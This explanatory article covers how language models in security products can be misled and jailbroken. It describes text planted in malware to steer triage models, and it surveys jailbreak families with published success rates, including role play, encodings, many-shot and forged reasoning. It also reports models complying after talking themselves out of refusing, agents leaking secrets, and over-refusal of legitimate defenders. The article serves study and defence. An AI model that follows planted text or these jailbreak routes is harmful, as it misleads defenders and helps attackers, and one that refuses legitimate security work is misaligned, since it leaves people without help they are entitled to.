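# Vulnerabilities that language models introduce into security systems: jailbreak prompts and obfuscated code

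## What new weaknesses does a language model bring into a security system?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text and code, that produces text in reply to text. Security companies began building LLMs into their products in 2023. The models now explain suspicious files, look for flaws in source code and summarise alerts for network defenders. Companies use them mainly to cope with the volume of material. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that collects suspicious files from companies and the public, receives more than two million samples a day. Quintero, Bennett and Tarter (2025) estimate in *Reversing at Scale* that even large operations closely studied fewer than 1% of new files by hand.

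An LLM introduces weaknesses that older security software did not have. Attackers can design malicious files to manipulate the model as well as to attack the victim's computer, and a model that helps defenders understand or write code can also help attackers do so.

Most of the deployed tools perform triage, the first sorting of files or alerts, which determines what gets closer inspection. Their main output is a verdict, such as malicious, suspicious or benign. VirusTotal's Code Insight gives a file a verdict and a written summary. VirusTotal (2026) describes a separate analyser on the same site, from the company Knostic, that labels code editor extensions benign, suspicious or malicious and adds a risk level. According to Microsoft, the Copilot assistant in its security product Defender automatically assesses a file when an analyst opens the file's page, and helps analysts decide whether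 a script is malicious. Coding agents, which are models that use software tools to work on a program, review proposed changes and flag lines before a developer accepts the changes.

These systems differ in how much they rely on the model's answer. When a model writes a summary for an analyst, a person still makes the decision. Microsoft's *Project Ire* describes an agent that reverse-engineers a program without human help and decides whether it is malicious, in some cases with enough evidence to justify blocking it automatically. In early tests on public collections of Windows drivers, the agent had a precision of 0.98 (98% of the files it called malicious were malicious) and a recall of 0.83 (it caught 83% of the malicious files). Microsoft plans to put the agent into Defender under the name Binary Analyzer.

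### One file's path to a verdict

Suppose a company's mail filter passes on a Windows program that nobody there has seen before. The program's author chose everything in it: the instructions the processor will run, the function names, the readable text, the company name and version number in the file's properties, and even the build date.

Ordinary software tools first perform static analysis on the file, which means examining the program without running it. One tool lists the readable strings, another lists the operating-system functions that the program calls, and a decompiler turns the compiled program back into approximate source code. The attacker controls much of what these tools extract, though not the tools themselves, so a reliable tool can perfectly copy a false string out of the file. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a study of models that help to work out what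 compiled programs do, distinguishes between which tool created a record and who controls its contents.

The next step is selecting what to show the model, because a full decompilation of a large program can exceed its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Code Insight's system for Apple programs therefore keeps the points where execution begins, the main imported and exported functions, relevant strings and summaries of selected functions, and sends them to Google's Gemini model in a single call. The defender sets the selection rule, but the attacker wrote the program it is applied to and can therefore influence what gets selected. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a study of false cover stories planted in malware, describes this condensed evidence as exploitable but necessary in practical systems, because the raw bytes of a production-size program exceed the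 context window.

The system then puts the extracted material and the analyst's question together in a prompt. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) uses about the simplest prompt possible. It contains an instruction to act as a malware expert, C code from the decompiler Ghidra, and a request for a true-or-false answer. An attacker normally cannot see or edit the question, but text from the attacker's file appears a few lines away from it.

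Finally, the model returns its verdict, often with a confidence score and an explanation. Anyone who can submit files and read the results, as on a public scanning site, can change a file and try again. A partial success may be enough. Choi and colleagues point out that security teams often work through their queues in order of severity, so downgrading a file from malicious to suspicious can delay its inspection. An agent may also use its initial assessment to choose the next tool, or save it in a note that a later report presents as established fact.

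Using several tools can make the problem worse. If an attacker plants a string that names some capability, the string extractor lists it, the decompiler shows it as a constant and an automatic summary repeats it. The model then has three records that seem to corroborate one another, although all three come from the same place in the file. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence confusion. To prevent it, a system has to track the provenance of each piece of evidence, meaning where it came from and who could have shaped it.

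Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* shows how ordinary such misleading material is. In May 2026 the company gave Project Ire a variant of LOTUSLITE, a program that gives intruders remote control of a Windows computer. One function wrote a setting that restarts the malware at every logon, but its name suggested that it handled a network driver. Ire flagged the name as suspicious, did not claim that the program intercepted network traffic, and reached the correct verdict. The file also contained a plain-text boast naming a known hacking group. Microsoft did not use the boast to identify the author and acknowledged that such a string could bias a model's verdict. Because this is a single sample that Microsoft chose, it is better evidence that the hazard exists than that Ire can resist it.

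### Instructions and data in one channel

A signature scanner compares a file with a list of known byte patterns or fingerprints. A rule-based scanner tests conditions, such as whether a file contains certain strings and calls a certain function. Attackers evade both by changing the file until nothing matches. If the file contains a sentence claiming that the program is harmless, the scanner processes it like any other bytes, without interpreting the claim.

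Researchers also fooled earlier detectors that used machine learning, for instance by adding harmless content to a malicious file. Choi and colleagues note that those detectors worked on numerical features of the file. With an LLM, the meaning of the added words also matters.

The reason lies in how an LLM processes a prompt. The software cuts the whole prompt into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and joins them into one sequence. From that sequence the model calculates a probability for every possible next token:

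P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token *n*)

Those *n* tokens include both the analyst's question and the strings from the suspicious file, and the formula has no separate input for instructions. Developers insert markers that label the system's text, the user's text and the output of tools, and they train models to give these different authority. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and training only makes the model more likely to follow them.

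NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many weaknesses of LLM applications to the missing separation between instructions and data. It compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts the comparison but warns against inferring that the two problems can be fixed the same way. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. LLMs have no equivalent safeguard, so David C expects that developers may only ever reduce the risk. This warning is more useful than the comparison to anyone designing a triage system, because it means they can't count on a future patch to remove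 the weakness.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside models for the boundary that role markers are supposed to create. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers, including the markers for the user, tool output and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate which role the model assigns to each token. Since the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

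The researchers next applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify). With the correct markers in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning text an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed all the markers and 85% when they wrapped the entire conversation in the user's markers. In that last test, the probe gave the reasoning text only a 2% probability of being the user's, so the text's style affected the result more than the markers did.

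A probe shows only a correlation, and this trace covers one short conversation, but other results in the same study make the explanation more convincing. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. A different attack imitated the model's own reasoning, and its success rate fell from 61% to 10% when the researchers rewrote the planted text to keep its argument but remove its style. In a triage system, marking a file's strings as "tool output" therefore gives weak protection if the strings don't read like tool output.

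An attacker may not need to give the model any instructions. A false but coherent explanation for a program's suspicious behavior can lead the model to the wrong verdict even when it follows the analyst's request exactly. Separating commands from data would not prevent this, because the explanation is part of the data the model is meant to evaluate.

Defenders accept these risks because matching fails on anything that nobody has catalogued. When Microsoft found its LOTUSLITE variant, one of the 72 security products on VirusTotal flagged it, and a week later 7 of 70 did. On 18 October 2025, VirusTotal ran a larger comparison on 9,981 Apple programs it had not seen before. More than 70 antivirus engines together flagged 67, and Code Insight flagged 164 as malicious. Quintero and colleagues found that 30 of the antivirus detections were false alarms from a single engine, and that Code Insight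 had caught several real pieces of malware that every engine missed. Many of its additional detections were less serious, such as adware and tools that generate pirated licence keys. It also wrongly flagged a harmless component of a programming tool after accurately describing what the component did. VirusTotal was testing its own product on one day's files and did not count the malware that both methods missed, so the result supports using a model alongside the older engines but is little evidence on whether a model could replace them.

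### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and obfuscation

Developers try to keep models from assisting with crime. Their safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that keep a model from helping with harmful requests. A refusal is a model's decision not to carry out a request, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The definition concerns the result. It covers a plea, a fictional frame or a string of nonsense characters, so long as the model ends up doing the prohibited thing. (Safety training leaves such gaps partly because it covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand.)

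Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives inside material the model was asked to process, such as a web page, an email or a suspicious file. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term, insists in *Prompt injection* that it applies only when an application has joined trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from somewhere else.

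A jailbreak is a result and an injection is a route, and they can occur together or separately. A user who persuades a chatbot to write malware by presenting it as a scene in a novel has achieved a jailbreak without needing an injection. Text in a file that instructs a triage model to report "benign" is an injection but not a jailbreak, because labelling files is the model's job and the label breaks no rule against harmful content. If a web page causes a coding agent to write malware that its safeguards should have blocked, the attacker has used an injection to achieve a jailbreak.

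Many published lists obscure the difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking. In *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, Li and Fung (2025) group the two as the first of four classes of threat, then list them separately in a table of attacks, while noting that they often overlap. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, says in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* that people often use the terms interchangeably. The web-page attack belongs under both headings. NIST is more careful, but it defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user, which excludes the web-page attack.

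Confusing prompt injection with jailbreaking can leave a system unprotected. Willison gives the example of a company that buys an "injection detector" trained on jailbreaks. The product may catch a disguised request for a napalm recipe but miss an email with instructions for an assistant to forward the latest sales figures. The email's content is harmless in itself and is dangerous only because of who wrote it and what the assistant can access.

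The word "obfuscation" causes similar confusion because people use it for two kinds of disguise. Code obfuscation makes a program harder to understand without changing its behaviour, and deobfuscation recovers a readable form. Malware authors and honest companies both obfuscate code to hide what it does, so obfuscation alone is poor evidence of bad intent. VirusTotal (2025) describes a Flash game with scrambled names and encryption routines, techniques used in both malware and copy-protected games. Code Insight found no malicious behaviour in the game.

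Jailbreakers disguise requests, for example by encoding them or writing them in an unusual language. NIST explains that such inputs fall outside the model's safety training but within its abilities, so the model can understand the request without refusing it. An attacker who disguises a program instead hopes the model will fail to work out what the code does. Better reading ability can therefore help a model recognize obfuscated malware while also increasing the range of disguised requests it can answer.

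### Four exposures

A security team that uses LLMs, or that faces attackers who use them, has four separate exposures.

| Exposure | What the attacker supplies | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model persuaded to help an attacker | A harmful request, often in disguise | The safeguards fail and the model provides the attack code or advice |
| A model steered by text in what it reads | Words inside a file, web page or code repository | The model obeys the words or accepts them as evidence |
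| A model that misreads disguised code | A program rewritten to hide its purpose | The model overlooks a flaw or malicious behaviour |
| A model used to disguise code | A program and a request to rewrite it | The model produces a version that detectors fail to recognise |

When attackers use a model to get help or disguise code, its developer can watch their accounts, limit their access or ban them, unless they run an open-weight model on their own computers. NIST notes that someone who can alter a model's parameters can also train it to stop refusing. Attackers may not need a jailbreak to get code disguised, because makers of legitimate software ask for the same thing.

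Attackers can use planted text and disguised code against a model that the defender operates. They do not need an account with the model's developer, only a way to get the model to read a file, and malware authors have already begun to include text addressed to AI tools in their files. Both attacks can lead the model to label a malicious program benign, and one file can combine them, but they require different remedies. Careful records of where text came from will not help a model work out what disguised code does. Even a model that analyzes code well may still be misled by a false explanation of the code's purpose.

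Researchers usually measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Studies define that goal differently, which can change the rate a great deal. Choi and colleagues report a strict rate, which counts only malicious files that the model relabels benign, and a soft rate, which also counts files downgraded to suspicious or unknown. Studies also differ in how much effort they assume from the attacker. Testing a fixed attack, which is the same for every file, gives little evidence about an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it.

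### Other weaknesses

LLMs also have weaknesses that matter to security teams but have less to do with jailbreaks or disguised code. OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for LLM applications still ranks prompt injection first, ahead of the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The ranking reflects expert judgement as well as recorded harm, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that few known incidents support the top place.

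Language models can suggest insecure code to developers because they learn from public code that contains mistakes. An attacker can also cause this deliberately by tampering with the training data.

Attackers can poison a language model's training data, which developers collect from all over the internet. NIST describes how an attacker could buy a lapsed web address that a dataset still lists and replace the page. Security data can be poisoned too. In one reported incident, someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform and caused the classifier behind VirusTotal to mislabel it.

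A model can leak confidential material from its training data or from the documents in its prompt. For a security team, those documents may contain passwords, network plans and details of an investigation.

**Excessive permissions.** An agent with access to more tools or accounts than its task requires can turn one wrong answer into an action, such as releasing a file from quarantine. OWASP calls this excessive agency and moved it from sixth place to third in 2026. In OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which backs the project, calls it the risk on which expert opinion most clearly matches the record of incidents.

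## Why do jailbreak prompts work?

A chat model learns to refuse late in its training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge and skill. They then train it on instructions paired with good replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In a final stage, often reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, people or another model score them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

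This process makes the model more likely to refuse inputs that resemble the training examples, but it doesn't give the model a rule that it must check before answering. Researchers have several explanations for why refusal fails on other inputs, and the explanations fit different kinds of jailbreak.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. One is competing objectives, in which the model's safety training conflicts with its training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. An attacker can add harmless-looking instructions to a harmful request, chosen so that an ordinary refusal would violate them. The model has learned to follow such instructions, and once it has begun a cooperative reply, its pretraining makes it unlikely to switch suddenly to a refusal.

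Wei and colleagues locate the conflict in the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 built, that quantity had roughly this form:

reward for the reply − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (success at predicting ordinary text)

The constants β and γ set the weight of the last two terms. Both terms preserve what the model learned earlier, so training always gives up some safety to satisfy them. Making the model larger does not remove this trade-off.

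To test the idea, the researchers tried 30 methods on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' safety tests. One method, which dictated how the reply should begin, succeeded on 22% of requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the researchers substituted a neutral opening. Another, which ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, succeeded on 25%, but never when the researchers reversed its rules. These comparisons support the explanation because the prompts differed mainly in the part that should create the conflict. However, the numbers are small, since 22% and 6% of 32 requests are seven and two.

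The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers far fewer kinds of text than pretraining does. When Wei and colleagues used a standard text encoding, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 with 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, apparently because it couldn't understand the encoded text, so the stronger models' ability to read it made them more vulnerable.

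Combinations of methods worked best. The strongest succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude v1.3, and for every request, at least one method worked. Developers have long since replaced both models, so these rates are out of date.

The researchers could not see either model's parameters or training data, so they could confirm their explanations only indirectly. The explanations are also more useful for classifying jailbreaks that have worked than for predicting which ones will. One popular role-play prompt succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4, while Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, although the same conflict of objectives should affect both models. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against harmful role play, but other methods still worked on it.

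Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation with compound attacks. It reports that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in the safety training.

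### Safety training that fades after a few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, could examine models directly because they used open-weight ones. They took the pretrained and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and gave both versions the same harmful answers to read. At each position *k* in an answer *y* to a request *x*, they measured how much the two versions disagreed about the next token:

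D(k) = KL( P_safe(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_pretrained(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained models' next-word predictions was large for the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but much smaller afterwards, when the safety-trained model predicted much as the pretrained model did.

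A few opening words can account for most of a model's apparent safety. Without any safety training, the pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests, and Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers forced replies to begin with a stock refusal phrase, the rates fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. In ordinary text, a reply that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so the models had already learned during pretraining how to finish a refusal.

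Qi and colleagues think both later stages of training encourage this shortcut. People who write example replies do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, so the model has no such examples to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model receives scores only for replies it produces. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so training can rarely penalise it for continuing one.

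The researchers then supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the safety-trained models continue. The attack success rate rose from near zero to more than 50% as they supplied more tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this. Further training can also undo the refusal quickly. After 100 harmful examples and six small updates, the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest changes were again in the opening tokens.

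These are 2024 results on small models, but later work supports the idea that depth matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard safety training with a staged version. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of a reply, and the resulting models better resisted attacks that supply the opening of the reply.

### Recognising harm without refusing

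*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model can still recognise harm once its reply is under way, even if its safety training is shallow. The model's internal signs of harm grew clearer as a harmful reply continued, but they did not stop the reply. Reading these signs required inserting special markers into the text.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar separation before the reply begins. The study recorded the internal activity of three small open models at the end of the user's request and again after the formatting markers that follow it. At the end of the request, the activity mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, even when the model then complied. After the markers, it mostly reflected whether the model would refuse. Removing the markers cut one Llama 3 model's refusal rate from 96% to 58.9%.

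The researchers tested cause and effect by changing the activity directly. Strengthening the pattern for harm made a model judge harmless requests to be harmful. Strengthening the pattern for refusal usually made the model refuse without changing its judgement of whether the request was harmful. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal pattern but left much of the harm pattern in place. *HARC* (2026) found both patterns in five model families, so the result is not specific to one developer's training.

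This separation helps explain why a model may comply with a request that it would classify as unsafe if asked. It does less to explain attacks that change the model's assessment of the request, as gradual steering over a conversation appears to do.

### Families of jailbreak

*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) concludes that jailbreaks work through several mechanisms rather than a single loophole. Most published methods fall into five families, though attackers often combine them.

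Role or authority framing gives the model a character to play, or gives the user a status that would make the request acceptable. It exploits competing objectives, because staying in character and believing what users say about their situation are normally part of being helpful. It also exploits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, since a model may treat text as authoritative because of how it sounds.

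Encoded and code-like requests, such as those that use a cipher or an unusual data format, exploit mismatched generalisation. A simple filter placed in front of a powerful model can't flag requests that only the powerful model can read. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Another family of jailbreak prompts fills a long context with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. It exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without a change to its parameters. Anil et al. (2024) found in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that the attack's effectiveness followed a power law up to hundreds of examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the relationship on Llama 3.1 8B, where the harmful reply became steadily more probable as examples were added.

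The power law is a problem for developers because harmless learning from examples follows the same kind of curve. Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author of the original study, reports that further safety training raised the number of examples an attacker needed but did not change the scaling. Modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Both figures are historical results from 2024, but context windows have not shrunk since. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, some already held a million tokens when the company published the attack.

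Gradual steering spreads a request over several turns, none of which looks very harmful alone. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training designed to interrupt harmful output. That training reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar single-prompt attacks to 3.8%, but an automated multi-turn attack succeeded 54.2% of the time.

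To find out why, the Microsoft researchers trained a classifier to use the model's internal activity to tell harmful single exchanges from harmless ones. They then applied it to the final replies of five successful jailbreak conversations. When they included more of the preceding conversation, the classifier generally labelled fewer tokens of the same reply as harmful. Presenting the whole conversation as one user message made almost no difference, so the accumulated context seems to matter more than who wrote each part. Five conversations are a small sample, and a classifier trained on single exchanges may be less reliable on long conversations, but the result is consistent with the failure of a defence trained on single prompts.

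In automated search, a program chooses the wording of the jailbreak prompt. Some programs use a model's parameters to find a string of characters that makes the model more likely to begin its reply cooperatively. Qi and colleagues point out that targeting the opening works because safety training is shallow, so a reply that begins cooperatively often continues that way. Other programs need only the model's replies. They may ask a second language model to revise failed prompts, or make random changes until a prompt succeeds.

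### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models work through a request in written steps before they reply. In deliberative alignment, developers train a model to recall safety policies and reason about them in these steps. The decision to refuse can then come at any point in the reasoning.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated several chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests to four open models, and several replies from each chain. Replies to the same request varied much less when the reasoning was held fixed, so the reasoning influences whether a model complies. They then examined requests for which the reasoning clearly determined the outcome. In a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning was often decisive. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to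 average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In gpt-oss-20b, the only one of the four with deliberative alignment, the decision formed more gradually. Reasoning alone may therefore only move the weak point from the start of the reply to the start of the reasoning.

Reasoning can also lead a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models that developers had trained further on mathematics or code. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, and the reasoning versions complied with 60% to 95% without any jailbreak attempt. In some cases the model assumed, without evidence, that the user was a security professional testing defences. When asked, the reasoning versions still classified the requests as unsafe with 95% to 99% accuracy. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025)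 describes the same pattern, in which a model identifies a risk and later overrides that assessment.

Yong and Bach found that as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning brought one 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate back above 95%. Their result therefore shows the risk of further training that leaves out safety, but not that reasoning inevitably weakens refusal.

An attacker can exploit a model's reasoning by imitating it. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests and tested six OpenAI models that had resisted at least 96% of ordinary jailbreaks. The forgeries succeeded on 17% to 52% of requests to the GPT-5 models of 2025 and on more than 80% of requests to the other three. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%), so the models probably did not evaluate the argument. When they put the forgery in a web page that an agent had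 to summarise, agents uploaded a file of secrets in 56% to 70% of attempts. An ordinary planted command succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one of the models.

### Why repeated attempts matter

A model that refuses a request 199 times out of 200 will usually look safe to someone who asks once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is

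1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 500, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can automate 500 attempts with little effort and may need only one useful answer.

Real attempts are not independent in this way. Some requests are much harder than others, so a failure suggests that the next attempt will probably fail too. Suppose that half the requests in a test succeed 1% of the time and the other half never succeed. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but after 500 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on only about half of them. Attempts that reuse the same wording can also fail for the same reason. However, an attacker can learn from each refusal and improve the next attempt, unless the developer notices the pattern and closes the account.

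*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on 159 harmful requests. A program made small random changes to the text of each request and tried up to 10,000 variants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the unaltered requests on a single try. With altered requests, the success rate rose to 41% after 100 attempts, 68% after 500 and 78% after 10,000. These figures are out of date, but the pattern of fast early gains followed by slower ones is still useful.

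Repeating the unaltered requests 500 times succeeded on only about 19% of them, whereas the independence formula with *p* = 0.6% predicts 95%. That prediction is rough, since 0.6% of 159 requests is a single request, but the gap is too large to ignore. Variation helped because it gave the attacker many different chances, but the jailbreaks it found were unreliable. Prompts that had worked once worked again only 15% to 46% of the time when resubmitted, depending on the model.

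For most models, the results approximately followed a power law:

−log(attack success rate) ≈ a × n⁻ᵇ

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. Every tenfold increase in attempts reduces the left-hand side by the same proportion, so the success rate keeps rising, but each further gain takes more attempts. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate for text prompts after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

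*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains where the curve comes from. In the same data, each individual request did follow 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, with its own value of *p*. Easy requests succeeded within a few attempts and left a shrinking group of very hard ones, which slowed the rise in the average success rate. The average follows a power law only if enough requests have *p* close to zero. For one Llama 3 model, every request eventually succeeded, so there was no such group and the average success rate rose faster than a power law.

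Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the power law is only approximate. In his model, each request has a basic difficulty, and each variant adds a random barrier that stays the same each time the variant is repeated. The exponent *b* then drifts upwards as attempts accumulate. A forecast that holds *b* constant would underestimate a persistent attacker's success rate, and Hughes and colleagues did underestimate the final rate for the models that were easiest to break. Biroli tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to their internal inputs, so the size of the drift in large commercial models is unknown.

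The number of attempts can also distort comparisons between attacks. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, gave five multi-turn methods the same limits on turns, retries and restarts, and some lost much of their apparent advantage. Repeated random sampling from one fixed plan could match methods that generated elaborate new plans. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how many attempts they allowed.

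### Security requests are a hard case

A model's reply depends on the text in its context and on chance, so the model is equally likely to refuse a defender and an attacker who send the same text. Both may ask how a flaw works, whether a piece of code can exploit it or how malware avoids detection. Safety training cannot teach a model to distinguish identical requests, so the model has to infer intent from the surrounding conversation, or the developer has to add information from outside it, such as a verified identity.

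Models often judge requests by their vocabulary instead. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which every participant was defending systems. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms common in attacks, compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Stating that the work was authorised did not remove the effect. The model with the strongest emphasis on safety refused 19.5% of requests, nearly three times the rate of the open model.

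A model that trusted such statements would be easy to deceive, since attackers can claim to be defenders. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the technical content of a request and giving little weight to its stated purpose. Under this framework, the decision depends on how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how technically complex the task is, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. This makes the trade-off explicit and should make decisions more consistent, but it can't remove the trade-off, because some attackers can also get any answer useful enough to defenders to justify the risk.

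Malicious requests are harder to recognize when an attacker splits the work into smaller tasks. In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) built a test that includes malicious programs split into a series of ordinary-looking coding tasks. Averaged over the whole test, which also contains single prompts, commercial models rejected between 13.0% and 54.5% of the requests and open models between 2.5% and 49.0%. The commercial models date from 2024, so their rates describe older systems, and a model that didn't reject a request didn't necessarily produce working malware. Additional training on such conversations raised rejection rates without reducing the models' ordinary coding ability, which suggests that a model can learn to consider the whole conversation when it judges the next request.

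## How hard is it to jailbreak a current model for a cyberattack?

In July 2026, the difficulty depended mainly on which company's model the attacker chose. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, ran the same set of jailbreaks against four leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend about $58 to find a reliable jailbreak for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no reliable jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

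### The price of a reliable jailbreak

The researchers gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted most of the techniques because developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate in public. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request itself, for instance inside a document the model has to complete. The rest add to the request or disguise it, with a persona, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. Software can combine the techniques in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced tester put together.

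The test covered five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), with 72 harmful requests in each. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 others. FAR.AI counted it as a universal jailbreak if it then succeeded on at least 75% of all 72. Many studies count a request as broken after one success in hundreds or thousands of attempts. FAR.AI's rule is stricter and closer to what an attacker needs, because an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak for one question after another without a new search.

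| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the tester's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

These counts include every combination that was universal in at least one of the five areas, so many of them may not work for cyberattacks. For cyber alone, FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok 4.5. (The price for one area can be lower than the overall price because of how the calculation treats jailbreaks that work in several areas.)

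Expertise made a large difference. More than three-quarters of the tester's combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The tester did best in the same areas where random search did best, which suggests that skill helped the tester exploit known weak points more than find new ones.

A random search that finds nothing in 1,000 combinations could still have missed some that work. If about 0.3% of all combinations worked, 1,000 independent draws would all miss 5% of the time. So at the usual 95% confidence, the search can't rule out that one combination in 330 works on Claude Fable 5, or about 300,000 of the 100 million. FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,000 is likewise a statistical lower bound, and the real cost could be far higher.

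FAR.AI tested the four models under nearly identical conditions, and the differences do not explain the result. It tested Gemini two weeks before the other three. It also first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting, and Grok and Gemini at their highest. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the two models that resisted were tested at a disadvantage. The automated graders missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that human labellers recognised and counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks, so the jailbreak counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

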